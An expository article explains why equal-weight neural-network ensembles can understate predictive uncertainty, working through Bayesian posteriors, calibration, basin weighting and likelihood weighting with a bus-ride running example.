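# Why equal-weight ensembles of neural networks can understate predictive uncertainty

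## How an ensemble of networks is used to express uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that all predict the same quantity. Practitioners average the members' predictions, usually giving each of the M members the weight 1/M. They use the differences between the predictions as a measure of uncertainty, treating the average as less reliable where the members disagree more. The standard deviation of the members' predictions at one input is called the spread. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes Deep Ensembles, the best-known version of this method, as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning.

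An ensemble can understate uncertainty. Its estimate depends on how much weight each network receives, which networks are included, and how the practitioner summarizes their predictions as a number or an interval. Distinguishing these causes requires some statistical terms, most of which also apply to a single network.

### What a network learns from data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, denoted together by θ. It takes an input x and returns a prediction. Suppose a commuter has logged the departure time and duration of her bus rides for a year, and wants a network to predict the duration y from the departure time x. Training starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the log.

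The most familiar loss is squared error, the square of the difference between predicted and actual duration. A network trained on it outputs a single number, say 30 minutes, with no indication of how far off that might be. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) instead used networks that output a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which together describe a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over the possible durations.

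Such a network assigns a probability to what actually happened. The likelihood is the probability (strictly, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) that it assigns to the whole set of training data D. If the N rides are independent of one another, the likelihood is a product with one factor per ride:

p(D|θ) = p(y₁|x₁,θ) × p(y₂|x₂,θ) × … × p(y_N|x_N,θ)

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flips the sign so that lower is better. The result is the negative log-likelihood. For one ride and a Gaussian it is

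−log p(y|x,θ) = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

The second term grows with the prediction error, and grows faster when the predicted variance is small. The first term grows with the variance, which penalises predicting a large variance for every ride. Suppose the network predicts 30 minutes and the ride takes 36. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 5.2 if the predicted standard deviation is 2 minutes, 2.3 if it is 6, and 3.0 if it is 20. The loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the error. If the variance is fixed, minimising this loss is the same as minimising squared error.

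### From one network to many

Many settings of the parameters will fit the log about equally well, and they may predict quite different durations for a departure time the commuter seldom tried. Bayesian statistics deals with this by giving every setting a probability instead of picking one. The prior p(θ) expresses how plausible each setting is before anyone looks at the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and dividing by whatever constant makes the total probability equal one, gives the posterior:

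p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

The commuter does not care about parameters, though. She wants to know about her next ride, and for that the relevant object is the predictive distribution:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The integral averages the distributions for y from all possible networks, weighting each by its network's posterior probability. For example, if only two networks were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and they predicted a 10% and a 60% chance of a ride longer than 40 minutes, the predictive distribution would give a chance of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

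Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual workaround, which is to draw M networks at random from the posterior and average their predictions with equal weights. Equal weights are right in that case because more probable networks are drawn more often. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) points out that a Deep Ensemble involves nearly the same arithmetic. Its members, however, are the end points of training runs, not draws from a posterior that was fixed in advance. Equal weights then amount to assuming that every member has the same posterior probability, as *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) notes.

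Three methods of producing members dominate practice.

- **Bagging.** The modeller draws N records at random, with replacement, from a training set of N, and trains one member on each such resample. A resample contains on average about 63% of the distinct records, so the members differ partly because their data differ.
- **Deep Ensembles.** The modeller trains every member on all the data, starting from different random parameters and taking the records in a different random order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members as a default.
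- **MC Dropout** (MC for Monte Carlo). The modeller trains a single network while switching off a random subset of its internal units at each step. The random switching stays on at prediction time, and each pattern of silenced units, called a mask, yields one member.

### Noise and ignorance

The commuter's 8:10 bus takes 27 minutes on one Monday and 34 on the next, because of traffic lights and the number of people boarding. Even a network with exactly the right parameters could not predict which Monday would be slow. This remaining noise is aleatoric uncertainty. Her log also has just two rides at five in the morning, too few to give a good estimate of the average duration at that hour. This is epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about which network is right, and twenty more early rides would remove most of it. "Aleatoric" means "relating to chance" and "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge",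 according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024).

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which inputs are measured. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If the commuter starts recording rainfall, for example, part of what looked like chance becomes predictable. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and calls the field's discussion incoherent, because researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty through variances, information and densities, which need not agree. Regression ensembles use the variance-based definition and estimate epistemic uncertainty from the spread of their members' predictions.

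The spread of an ensemble's predictions is an incomplete estimate of epistemic uncertainty, even in principle. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) divides this uncertainty into two parts. Training may have missed the best function the network can represent, and the network may be unable to represent the true function. Because of the second problem, members with the same architecture can all be wrong in the same direction, and their spread will then stay small.

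### The variance of an equal-weight ensemble

The law of total variance combines noise and disagreement into one figure. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) gives the general statement: the variance of a quantity is the average of its conditional variances plus the variance of its conditional means. For M equally weighted members, with μ̄(x) the average of their means, this becomes

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

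The average of the members' own variances estimates the aleatoric part. The variance of their means, which is the square of the spread, estimates the epistemic part. Here are three members with invented predictions for one bus ride:

| Member | Predicted mean (minutes) | Predicted variance (minutes²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 33 | 12 |

The average variance is (8 + 10 + 12)/3 = 10. The means average 30 and deviate from it by −3, 0 and +3, so their variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The total variance is 10 + 6 = 16, so the overall standard deviation is 4 minutes. The standard deviation of the means alone is √6, or about 2.4 minutes.

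Sluijterman and colleagues divide the squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M when they compute the epistemic part for Bagging, which is the standard correction for estimating a variance from a sample. With three members, this raises the epistemic part from 6 to 9. With fifty, the increase would be only about 2%.

### Coverage and calibration

A variance is harder to check against data than an interval, since each ride happens only once. Treating the ensemble's prediction as a Gaussian with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 4 gives a central 95% interval of 22.2 to 37.8 minutes. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside intervals of a stated level. To measure it, one computes an interval for each of many rides held out of training and finds the share whose durations fall inside.

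*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) defines coverage below the stated level as over-confidence. Coverage well above that level means under-confidence. Any method can reach high coverage with extremely wide intervals, so when two methods both attain the stated level, *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) prefers the one with narrower intervals.

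Predictions are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies at every level. For example, 50% intervals should contain half of the outcomes, 90% intervals should contain 90% of them, and events given a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. If a model understates uncertainty, a calibration test will show that its intervals contain a smaller share of outcomes than stated, such as 95% intervals that contain fewer than 95% of outcomes.

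In the bus example, suppose ride times do have a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, but all three members predict a mean of exactly 30. The epistemic part of the variance drops to zero, and the total variance falls from 16 to 10. The "95%" interval then shrinks to between 23.8 and 36.2 minutes and contains about 88% of rides. If the modeller instead keeps the original members but uses only the spread of their predicted means, leaving out the noise, the interval runs from 25.2 to 34.8 minutes and contains about 77% of rides.

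Some ensembles leave out the noise in practice, and their intervals can be far too narrow as a result. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on squared error to predict the release year of songs from audio features, and used the variance of the five predictions as the only measure of uncertainty. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the test outcomes. Their method, which learns the variance, was well calibrated on the same data. Reweighting the five networks would not have supplied the missing noise term, so this result is not evidence against equal weights. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared five-member ensembles of both kinds on forest biomass and concluded that learning the variance, by training on the likelihood, was necessary but not sufficient for well-calibrated intervals.

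Coverage also has a weakness, because it is averaged over inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues simulated data whose noise varied with the input and built 90% intervals by two methods that both assumed constant noise. Average coverage favoured Bagging, at 86% compared with 83% for MC Dropout. When they repeated the simulation 100 times and computed coverage separately at each input, Bagging's intervals were much too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others, and MC Dropout scored better.

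In another simulation, where training inputs were sparse near zero, MC Dropout's average coverage at the 80% level was more accurate than Bagging's (83.1% against 86.8%). But MC Dropout's estimate of epistemic uncertainty shrank in the sparse region, where it should have grown, while Bagging's did grow. A method can therefore have good average coverage and still misestimate uncertainty at the inputs where the estimate is most needed.

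### Held-out outcomes and the exact posterior

Researchers judge an ensemble's uncertainty against either held-out outcomes, which are data kept back from training, or the exact posterior. Coverage and test log-likelihood both use held-out outcomes. Test log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability density that the predictive distribution assigns to those outcomes, and higher is better. Comparing an ensemble with the exact posterior means checking whether its predictive distribution matches the integral above. Researchers can't compute that integral exactly, so they approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples from a posterior by a long random walk. For neural networks, they mostly use a variant called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

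An ensemble can have a good test log-likelihood and still understate uncertainty. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compares HMC with an approximation that needs less computation, on a small regression problem with a gap in the inputs. The two methods gave the same mean prediction, but the approximation was far less uncertain inside the gap. It still had the better test log-likelihood, −0.25 against −0.42. The true curve happened to pass close to the shared mean, where HMC's wider predictive distribution had lower density.

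Yao and colleagues chose a second problem so that the prior suited the data. They found that 95% intervals from HMC contained 86% of test outcomes, compared with 84% for an ensemble and 60% for dropout. The ensemble's coverage fell 11 percentage points short of the stated 95%, but coverage from HMC, the reference posterior, also fell 9 points short. Matching the posterior's coverage exactly would have reduced the ensemble's shortfall by only 2 points.

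Even in linear regression, test log-likelihood can improve as the approximate posterior becomes less accurate. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, fitted a straight line to 100 points, wrongly assuming that the noise was constant. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then deliberately widened an approximate posterior in steps, and the test log-likelihood kept improving. The best-scoring version put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99. Its extra parameter uncertainty compensated for the model's incorrect noise assumption.

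Izmailov and colleagues compared a Deep Ensemble of 50 networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) at a realistic scale, using 512 specialised processors to run HMC on a network that classifies small photographs. The ensemble's predictions were more confident than HMC's, so it understated uncertainty relative to the posterior. Measured against the actual labels, however, it was among the best-calibrated methods they tried, and its confidence tended, if anything, to be lower than its accuracy. On corrupted versions of the photographs, the ensemble classified 77% correctly and HMC classified 71% correctly.

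## The assumption that every trained network is equally plausible

The integral for the predictive distribution runs over every possible setting of a network's parameters, but an ensemble evaluates it at only M settings. An equal-weight ensemble in effect replaces the posterior with

p(θ|D) ≈ (1/M) [δ(θ − θ₁) + δ(θ − θ₂) + … + δ(θ − θ_M)]

where θₘ stands for the parameters of member m, and δ is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability at one location. Substituting this into the integral leaves the plain average of the members' predictive distributions, (1/M) Σ p(y|x,θₘ). *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) derives the usual Deep Ensemble formulas in this way.

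The approximation assumes that all M networks in the ensemble have the same probability and that every other network has probability zero, even one whose weights differ from a member's only in the sixth decimal place. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) states the first assumption explicitly.

### Posterior draws and trained networks

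Equal weights of 1/M are correct for independent draws from the posterior, because the draws already reflect how probable each network is. If two networks have posterior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, ten draws contain on average eight copies of the first and two of the second. A modeller who also weighted each draw by its posterior probability would count plausibility twice and give the first network 94% of the total weight.

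Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, give another reason to prefer equal weights when all draws come from the same correct distribution. Any fixed weights that sum to one then give the right answer on average, and equal weights do so with the least random error.

Trained members are also random draws, but from the training distribution q(θ), the distribution over finished networks that the training procedure produces across random seeds, resamples or dropout masks. It depends on the starting parameters, the learning rate and the stopping time, none of which appears in the posterior. Nobody has written q(θ) down for a realistic network. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derived it for an idealised Deep Ensemble, in which training takes infinitely small steps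 downhill and the loss has separate local minima m₁, m₂ and so on:

q(θ) = Σᵢ Q₀(Θᵢ) δ(θ − mᵢ)

Here Θᵢ is the set of starting points from which training ends at mᵢ, and Q₀(Θᵢ) is the probability that a random start falls in that set. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the chance that a posterior draw falls in the region around a minimum is instead proportional to the posterior integrated over that region. Training can reach a minimum from a large share of random starts even if the region around it holds little posterior probability. An equal-weight ensemble therefore weights solutions by how often training reaches them, which may not match how plausible they are.

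The mismatch can be very large. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman drew 30 numbers from two bell curves, on average two thirds from one centred on 5 and the rest from one centred on −5. They then fitted a model with the correct proportions but unknown centres. Its posterior has a correct solution and a wrong one with the centres swapped. Four of eight sampling runs got stuck at the wrong solution, so weighting the runs equally gives that solution 50% of the weight. If 20 of the 30 numbers came from the curve centred on 5, the correct solution is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable as the wrong one.

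### A two-basin example

A basin is a region of parameter space around one low-loss solution. Suppose the posterior for the commuter's network has two basins. Networks in basin A predict that the five-in-the-morning ride will take 30 minutes, and they hold 70% of the posterior probability. Networks in basin B predict 45 minutes and hold the other 30%. Training ends in A 90% of the time and in B 10%.

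As the modeller adds members, the equal-weight average converges to 90/10. The predicted mean approaches 31.5 minutes instead of the correct 34.5, and the spread approaches 4.5 minutes instead of 6.9. Extra members reduce the random error around these wrong values but do not correct them.

To correct the proportions, the modeller would weight each member by its posterior density divided by the density with which training generates that network. This importance weight is 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for members in basin A and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for members in basin B. Basin A then counts for 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.7 and basin B for 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, matching their posterior shares. For a real network, the modeller knows neither the posterior shares nor the training frequencies.

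With five members, the usual default, the more likely problem is that the ensemble misses B altogether. All five members end in A with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, in which case their spread is zero. Exactly one member ends in B with probability 0.33, giving B a weight of 20%, and two or more do with probability 0.08. The modeller would need 29 members for a 95% chance of finding B. Part of this risk comes from the small sample size, since five exact posterior draws would also miss B with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.17.

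*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) says that a Deep Ensemble needs enough trained networks, with enough variation among them, to approximate the posterior. Training enough networks is difficult in practice because the compute required grows in proportion to their number.

### Wrong weights, missing members and poor summaries

An ensemble in this example can mislead in three ways, each with its own remedy. If both basins have members but in the proportions 90/10, the weights are wrong and need correcting. If no member comes from B, the modeller has to find new networks. Even if the members and weights are right, the summary can be poor, because the correct mean of 34.5 minutes, reported alone, is a duration that neither basin predicts.

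Reweighting cannot make up for a network that is missing from the ensemble. With any non-negative weights that sum to one, the weighted mean lies between the members' lowest and highest predictions. If all five members predict 30 minutes, every choice of weights gives a mean of 30 minutes and a spread of zero. Their agreement is also no evidence that B does not exist.

Yao, Vehtari and Gelman acknowledge that their own method, which chooses weights by cross-validation, may miss a region of high posterior probability after any number of runs. But they point out that missing a region does no harm if its networks make the same predictions as networks already in the ensemble. Neural networks have many such duplicates. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters but leaves the function unchanged.

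### How closely training follows the posterior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured the training distribution directly on a small problem. They trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and repeated the training a million times from new random parameters. They counted trained networks as the same function if they gave identical labels to 100 test images, which can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide Bayesian network.

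The two sets of frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the probabilities of possible functions range over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws.

So a million training runs missed almost no plausible functions. The evidence that equal weights are accurate is weaker. Training in the two-basin example reaches B a third as often as it should, and that error is well within a factor of ten. The comparison also doesn't measure differences in confidence between networks that give the same labels, or cover continuous predictions such as the duration of a bus ride. Mingard and colleagues also found that the batch size, the number of records per training step, changed how often training reached each function.

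Wild and colleagues offer a reason why such errors may be hard to notice in practice. They call Deep Ensembles non-Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense, because q(θ) is not the posterior. They compare them with two variants that add noise during training, one of which also makes members repel each other. In theory, both variants' members converge to a well-defined target distribution, but none of the three methods was consistently better on eight regression datasets.

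A toy problem with 2,000 local minima and 20 ensemble members suggested why. Sixteen members were each alone in a minimum, and they ended in nearly the same places under all three methods because members rarely left the first minimum they reached. With so few members, the theoretical differences between the methods had little effect.

### Wilson and Izmailov's defence

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that an ensemble can approximate the Bayesian integral well even if its members are not draws from the posterior. They develop the argument and answer objections to it in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021).

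They start from the fact that a modeller usually has enough computing power to evaluate only 10 to 100 networks in a space with millions of dimensions. Random posterior draws are therefore wasteful, since some may be improbable and others redundant. It's better to choose networks that lie in regions with a lot of posterior probability and make different predictions. Retraining from new random parameters tends to produce such networks, because the runs all reach low loss but end in different basins. Predictions change little within a basin, they argue, so a network from a new basin improves the approximation more than a second network from the same one.

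One test of this used a small regression problem, with 200 HMC chains supplying a nearly exact reference. Between the clusters of training inputs, an ensemble of 50 networks had about the same uncertainty as the reference. A variational approximation, which fits a simple distribution to a single basin, was extremely overconfident there. Adding members brought the ensemble's predictive distribution closer to the reference, while drawing more networks from the variational approximation made almost no difference.

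This is good evidence that covering several basins matters, but it less clearly supports equal weights. They give two arguments for equal weights. One is that asking for unequal weights makes no sense once we view the ensemble as numerical integration. But numerical integration rules often use unequal weights. Simpson's rule, for instance, weights three evenly spaced points in the ratio 1:4:1. The points can be chosen for their usefulness rather than drawn at random, but each needs a weight that reflects how much of the integral it represents.

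They also argue that the correct weights would be nearly equal anyway, because trained networks have very similar losses and the posterior has a similar shape around each of them. But the losses and shapes would have to be extremely similar. With 10,000 records, a difference of 0.001 in average negative log-likelihood changes the likelihood by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Similarly, a basin that is 0.001% wider in each of a million directions has about 22,000 times the volume. These two effects may offset each other or compound. As Yao, Vehtari and Gelman point out, finding the relative weights requires integrating the posterior over each region, which is difficult. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* also warns that local maxima of the posterior may differ greatly in probability, and that several random starts may end at the same one.

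Wilson and Izmailov concede that a Deep Ensemble does not converge to the posterior as members are added. They reply that most approximations called Bayesian don't either. This is a fair objection to calling only Deep Ensembles non-Bayesian, but it doesn't remove the error in the two-basin example.

Other comparisons support the narrower claim that Deep Ensembles often beat the alternatives. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) says the method basically relies on the hope that members reach different high-probability regions, but finds its approximation better in many cases than that of a standard variational method. In a worked example from the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), an ensemble also did better than simple variational inference, although its means and standard deviations clearly differed from those of MCMC. Grogan and colleagues used 40 equally weighted networks to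 predict turbulence coefficients. Outside the range of the training data, the ensemble had a better negative log-likelihood than MC Dropout, variational inference or a Gaussian process. They did not test other weights on the same networks, so their result doesn't show whether equal weights were the best choice.

### A prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues defend equal weights in a different way, by changing the prior. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the modeller fixes the prior before seeing the data. In empirical Bayes, the modeller uses the data to choose the prior π(θ), here by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the average likelihood under that prior:

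p_π(D) = ∫ p(D|θ) π(θ) dθ

Suppose only three networks exist, with likelihoods of 4, 4 and 1 in arbitrary units. A prior that gives each network a probability of one third has a marginal likelihood of 3. Moving all the probability to the first two networks raises it to 4. No prior can do better, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Similarly, for any number of networks, if the modeller may choose any prior, the marginal likelihood is highest when all the probability is on networks that attain the maximum likelihood.

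The posterior is proportional to this prior times the likelihood. Every network with positive prior probability has the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior.

If each training run of a Deep Ensemble reaches the maximum likelihood, then a prior that puts probability 1/M on each of the M trained networks is one of the best priors, and its posterior is the same distribution. Averaging the members with equal weights then gives the exact Bayesian predictive distribution for that prior. This is consistent with the finding of Wild and colleagues that Deep Ensembles are not Bayesian, because they assume a prior fixed in advance.

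The proof requires training to reach the maximum likelihood exactly, which early stopping and penalties on large parameters usually prevent. For networks that predict a variance, a maximum may not exist, because a network that fits one record exactly can increase the likelihood without limit by shrinking its predicted variance there. Restricting the parameters to a bounded range can guarantee a maximum, but training would still have to find it.

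The proof also applies to unequal weights. In the three-network example, the marginal likelihood is 4 whether the first two networks get 50% each, they get 90% and 10%, or one of them gets 100%. By this argument, a single network with maximum likelihood also performs exact Bayesian inference, with no epistemic uncertainty. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal in this sense and that their result gives no way to tell which one yields the best uncertainty estimates. They also mention the objection that such priors are too strong because they "trivialize Bayesian inference". Their result shows that equal weights are compatible with Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show that the resulting spread is wide enough.

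### What point masses leave out

A prior made of M point masses assigns probability 1, before any data are seen, to the correct network being one of those M. But the modeller found those networks by fitting them to the data. New data could shift probability among them, but no amount of data could give probability to a network outside the set. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty therefore consists entirely of disagreement among its members.

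The variance formula shows what is missing. The full epistemic variance is the variance between basins plus the average variance within them, and point masses set the part within basins to zero. Suppose that in the bus example the predicted means within each basin have a standard deviation of 3 minutes:

| Distribution over networks | Standard deviation of predicted means (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Full posterior: 70/30, with variation within basins | 7.5 |
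| Point masses in the correct proportions, 70/30 | 6.9 |
| Point masses in the training proportions, 90/10 | 4.5 |
| Five members, all in basin A | 0 |

With these numbers, ignoring the variation within basins causes much less error than missing a basin. Real posteriors may not divide so neatly into basins. Izmailov and colleagues compared several HMC chains on their image classifier and found that one chain captured the diversity of most predictions almost as well as several chains together. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated basins, so they concluded that connected regions of the posterior contain networks with quite different predictions. This weakens the claim that predictions change little within a basin and suggests a point mass may leave out more variation than the bus example implies.

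Adding this variation back has had mixed results. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) replaced each point mass with a distribution around the trained network, using several methods on four datasets. On test log-likelihood, the version without local variation had the worst average rank of five methods for single networks (4.6) but the best for ensembles of 20 (2.2). The versions with local variation did slightly better on data unlike the training data, but often did worse on data similar to it. Wilson and Izmailov also found a clear benefit from local variation on heavily corrupted photographs. Local variation seems to help mainly when the inputs differ from the training data.

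Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, tried to learn a less extreme prior that favours well-fitting networks without concentrating entirely on a few points. They applied it only to the network's last layer. A single model of this kind performed about as well as other methods that use similar compute, but worse than a Deep Ensemble.

They also combined five such models and tested whether their disagreement could separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The score was the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. On pictures of clothing, the score rose from 0.84 for an ordinary five-member ensemble to 0.89 for the combined models. On small photographs, it rose from 0.91 to 0.95. Five networks with dropout scored 0.89 and 0.93 on the same tests, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning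 the prior.

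## Weighting networks by their likelihood

An equal-weight ensemble ignores how well each member fits the training data. Likelihood weighting instead gives each member a weight proportional to the probability it assigns to those data. This is generally incorrect for networks trained in the usual way, though it can be correct for members obtained in other ways.

### How the source of the members determines their weights

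Suppose the modeller generates M networks at random from a distribution with density g(θ). The predictive distribution is an integral over the posterior, and multiplying and dividing by g(θ) inside the integral leaves it unchanged:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) [p(θ|D) / g(θ)] g(θ) dθ

The right-hand side is an average over networks generated from g, in which each prediction is multiplied by the ratio in brackets. That ratio is the importance weight from the two-basin example. Nobody can compute the normalising constant of the posterior for a realistic network, but it is the same for every member and cancels when the modeller divides the weights by their sum. This leaves

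wₘ ∝ p(D|θₘ) p(θₘ) / g(θₘ)

The method works only if g is positive wherever the posterior is. Three choices of g cover the cases of interest:

| Source of the members | Density g(θ) | Correct weight, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the prior, with no training | prior | likelihood |
| Random draws from the posterior | posterior | 1 (equal weights) |
| Training runs | q(θ) | prior × likelihood ÷ q(θ) |

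Likelihood weighting is therefore correct for untrained networks drawn from the prior, but it is rarely practical. Suppose the commuter's model had a single parameter, the average ride time, with a prior spread evenly from 0 to 100 minutes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, 256 rides give an estimate of the average with a standard deviation of 0.25 minutes. About 1% of prior draws would land within two of these smaller standard deviations, or 0.5 minutes, of the estimate. With ten parameters that the data determine equally well, the share falls to 1 in 10²⁰, and even a small neural network has hundreds of parameters. Nested sampling, which a later section covers, addresses this problem by replacing badly fitting draws in stages.

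Weighting by likelihood is useful when the average includes every candidate, good or bad. In *Why Averaging Classifiers Can Protect Against Overfitting*, Freund et al. study a classifier that averages every hypothesis in a class, with weights that fall exponentially with training error. They show that its predictions are much more stable than those of the single best hypothesis. Equal weights would be a poor choice there, because the bad hypotheses would outweigh the good ones. Deep Ensembles don't have this problem, because training has already removed the bad candidates.

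### What likelihood weights do to the spread

Here are three members with invented log-likelihoods and predictions:

| Member | Log-likelihood | Likelihood relative to the best | Weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 1 | 0.727 | 2 |
| 2 | −101 | 0.368 | 0.268 | 3 |
| 3 | −105 | 0.0067 | 0.005 | 8 |

With equal weights, the mean prediction is 4.33 and the spread is 2.62. With likelihood weights, the mean is 2.30 and the spread is 0.60, less than a quarter as wide. Member 3 has only half a percent of the weight but still accounts for about 45% of the remaining variance, because its prediction is so far from the others.

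The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted members an unequally weighted ensemble is worth:

effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_M²)

It equals M when all weights are equal and 1 when one member has all the weight. Here it is 1.66, so training three networks gives the benefit of fewer than two.

Likelihood weighting can also widen the spread. If the members predicting 2 and 8 both had a log-likelihood of −100, and the member predicting 3 had −105, the spread would rise from 2.62 to 3.00. The spread shrinks when the members with outlying predictions fit worse. It also shrinks when one member takes nearly all the weight, whatever the others predict.

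Large datasets make that second outcome likely. As noted in the previous section, a difference of 0.001 nats per record (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) adds up over 10,000 records to odds of about 22,000 to 1. In an ensemble of two such networks, the better one gets 99.995% of the weight, and the effective sample size is 1.0001. If their predictions for a bus ride differ by 10 minutes, the spread is 5 minutes with equal weights and 4 seconds with likelihood weights.

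A gap of that size can easily arise by chance. Suppose both networks are wrong but fit equally well on average. The difference between their log-likelihoods will still vary from record to record, say with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 10,000 independent records, the total difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 nats, so odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of either network would be unremarkable. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, likewise warn that comparing models by posterior probability tends to favour one candidate disproportionately.

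The weights also depend heavily on the assumed noise. For Gaussian predictions with a fixed variance, halving the assumed standard deviation multiplies every gap in log-likelihood by four. The gaps of 1 and 5 nats in the table would become 4 and 20, and the first member's weight would rise from 73% to 98%. Treating correlated records as independent has a similar effect, because it counts shared information more than once. A more cautious approach, described in a later section, is to admit every network whose likelihood exceeds some fraction of the best.

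### Using the data twice

The correct importance weight for a trained network is its prior times its likelihood, divided by q(θ), the density with which training produces it. If a modeller leaves out the division by q(θ), then as the number of members grows, the weighted ensemble converges to a distribution proportional to q(θ) p(θ) p(D|θ), or to q(θ) p(D|θ) if the weights also leave out the prior. Training already makes q(θ) favour networks that fit the data, so weighting by the likelihood uses the data a second time.

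The effect is easiest to calculate if training happens to draw networks exactly from the posterior. Weighting those draws by their likelihood gives a distribution proportional to

p(θ) × p(D|θ)²

The commuter would get this posterior if she copied every ride in her log and treated the copies as new rides. For an average estimated from N rides with noise σ and a flat prior, the correct posterior has a standard deviation of σ/√N. Counting the rides twice reduces it to σ/√(2N), which is 29% narrower, and adding ensemble members doesn't remove this error.

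Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, use weights of this type with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. They describe the ensemble as a sample from the posterior, then weight each of its ten trees by its likelihood, assuming a uniform prior. If the trees were posterior draws, equal weights would be correct, and weighting by likelihood would use the data twice. The uncertainty estimates still helped decide which cases the classifier should decline, and accuracy rose as it declined more. They didn't test an equal-weight version, so the experiment doesn't show how much using the data twice harmed the results.

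Reusing the training data to weight the networks also rewards overfitting. If the modeller stops one training run after 100 passes through the data and another after 200, the second network will usually have the higher training likelihood. Some of that advantage may come from memorised noise, and the second network may predict new rides less well. Dividing by the exact q(θ) would correct for how often training produces each network, but not for a model or prior that makes memorised noise look plausible.

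### The volume of a basin

A member often stands for a whole basin of similar networks. The basin's share of the posterior depends on the likelihood at its best point and on how much parameter space it occupies. If the posterior within the basin is roughly Gaussian, its total probability is

basin probability ∝ p(D|θ*) p(θ*) × (2π)^(d/2) / √det(H)

Here θ* is the best point, d is the number of parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ*. A flat, wide basin has small second derivatives, so the determinant of H is small and the basin's probability is larger.

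Suppose a network has one parameter and a flat prior. Its best log-likelihood is −100 in basin A and −101 in basin B, but B is ten times as wide. Weighting by likelihood alone gives A 73% of the weight. B's peak likelihood is 0.368 times A's, so including the widths reduces A's share to 1 × 1 / (1 × 1 + 0.368 × 10), or 21%. Likelihood weighting therefore favours the wrong basin here, even though the likelihoods are exact.

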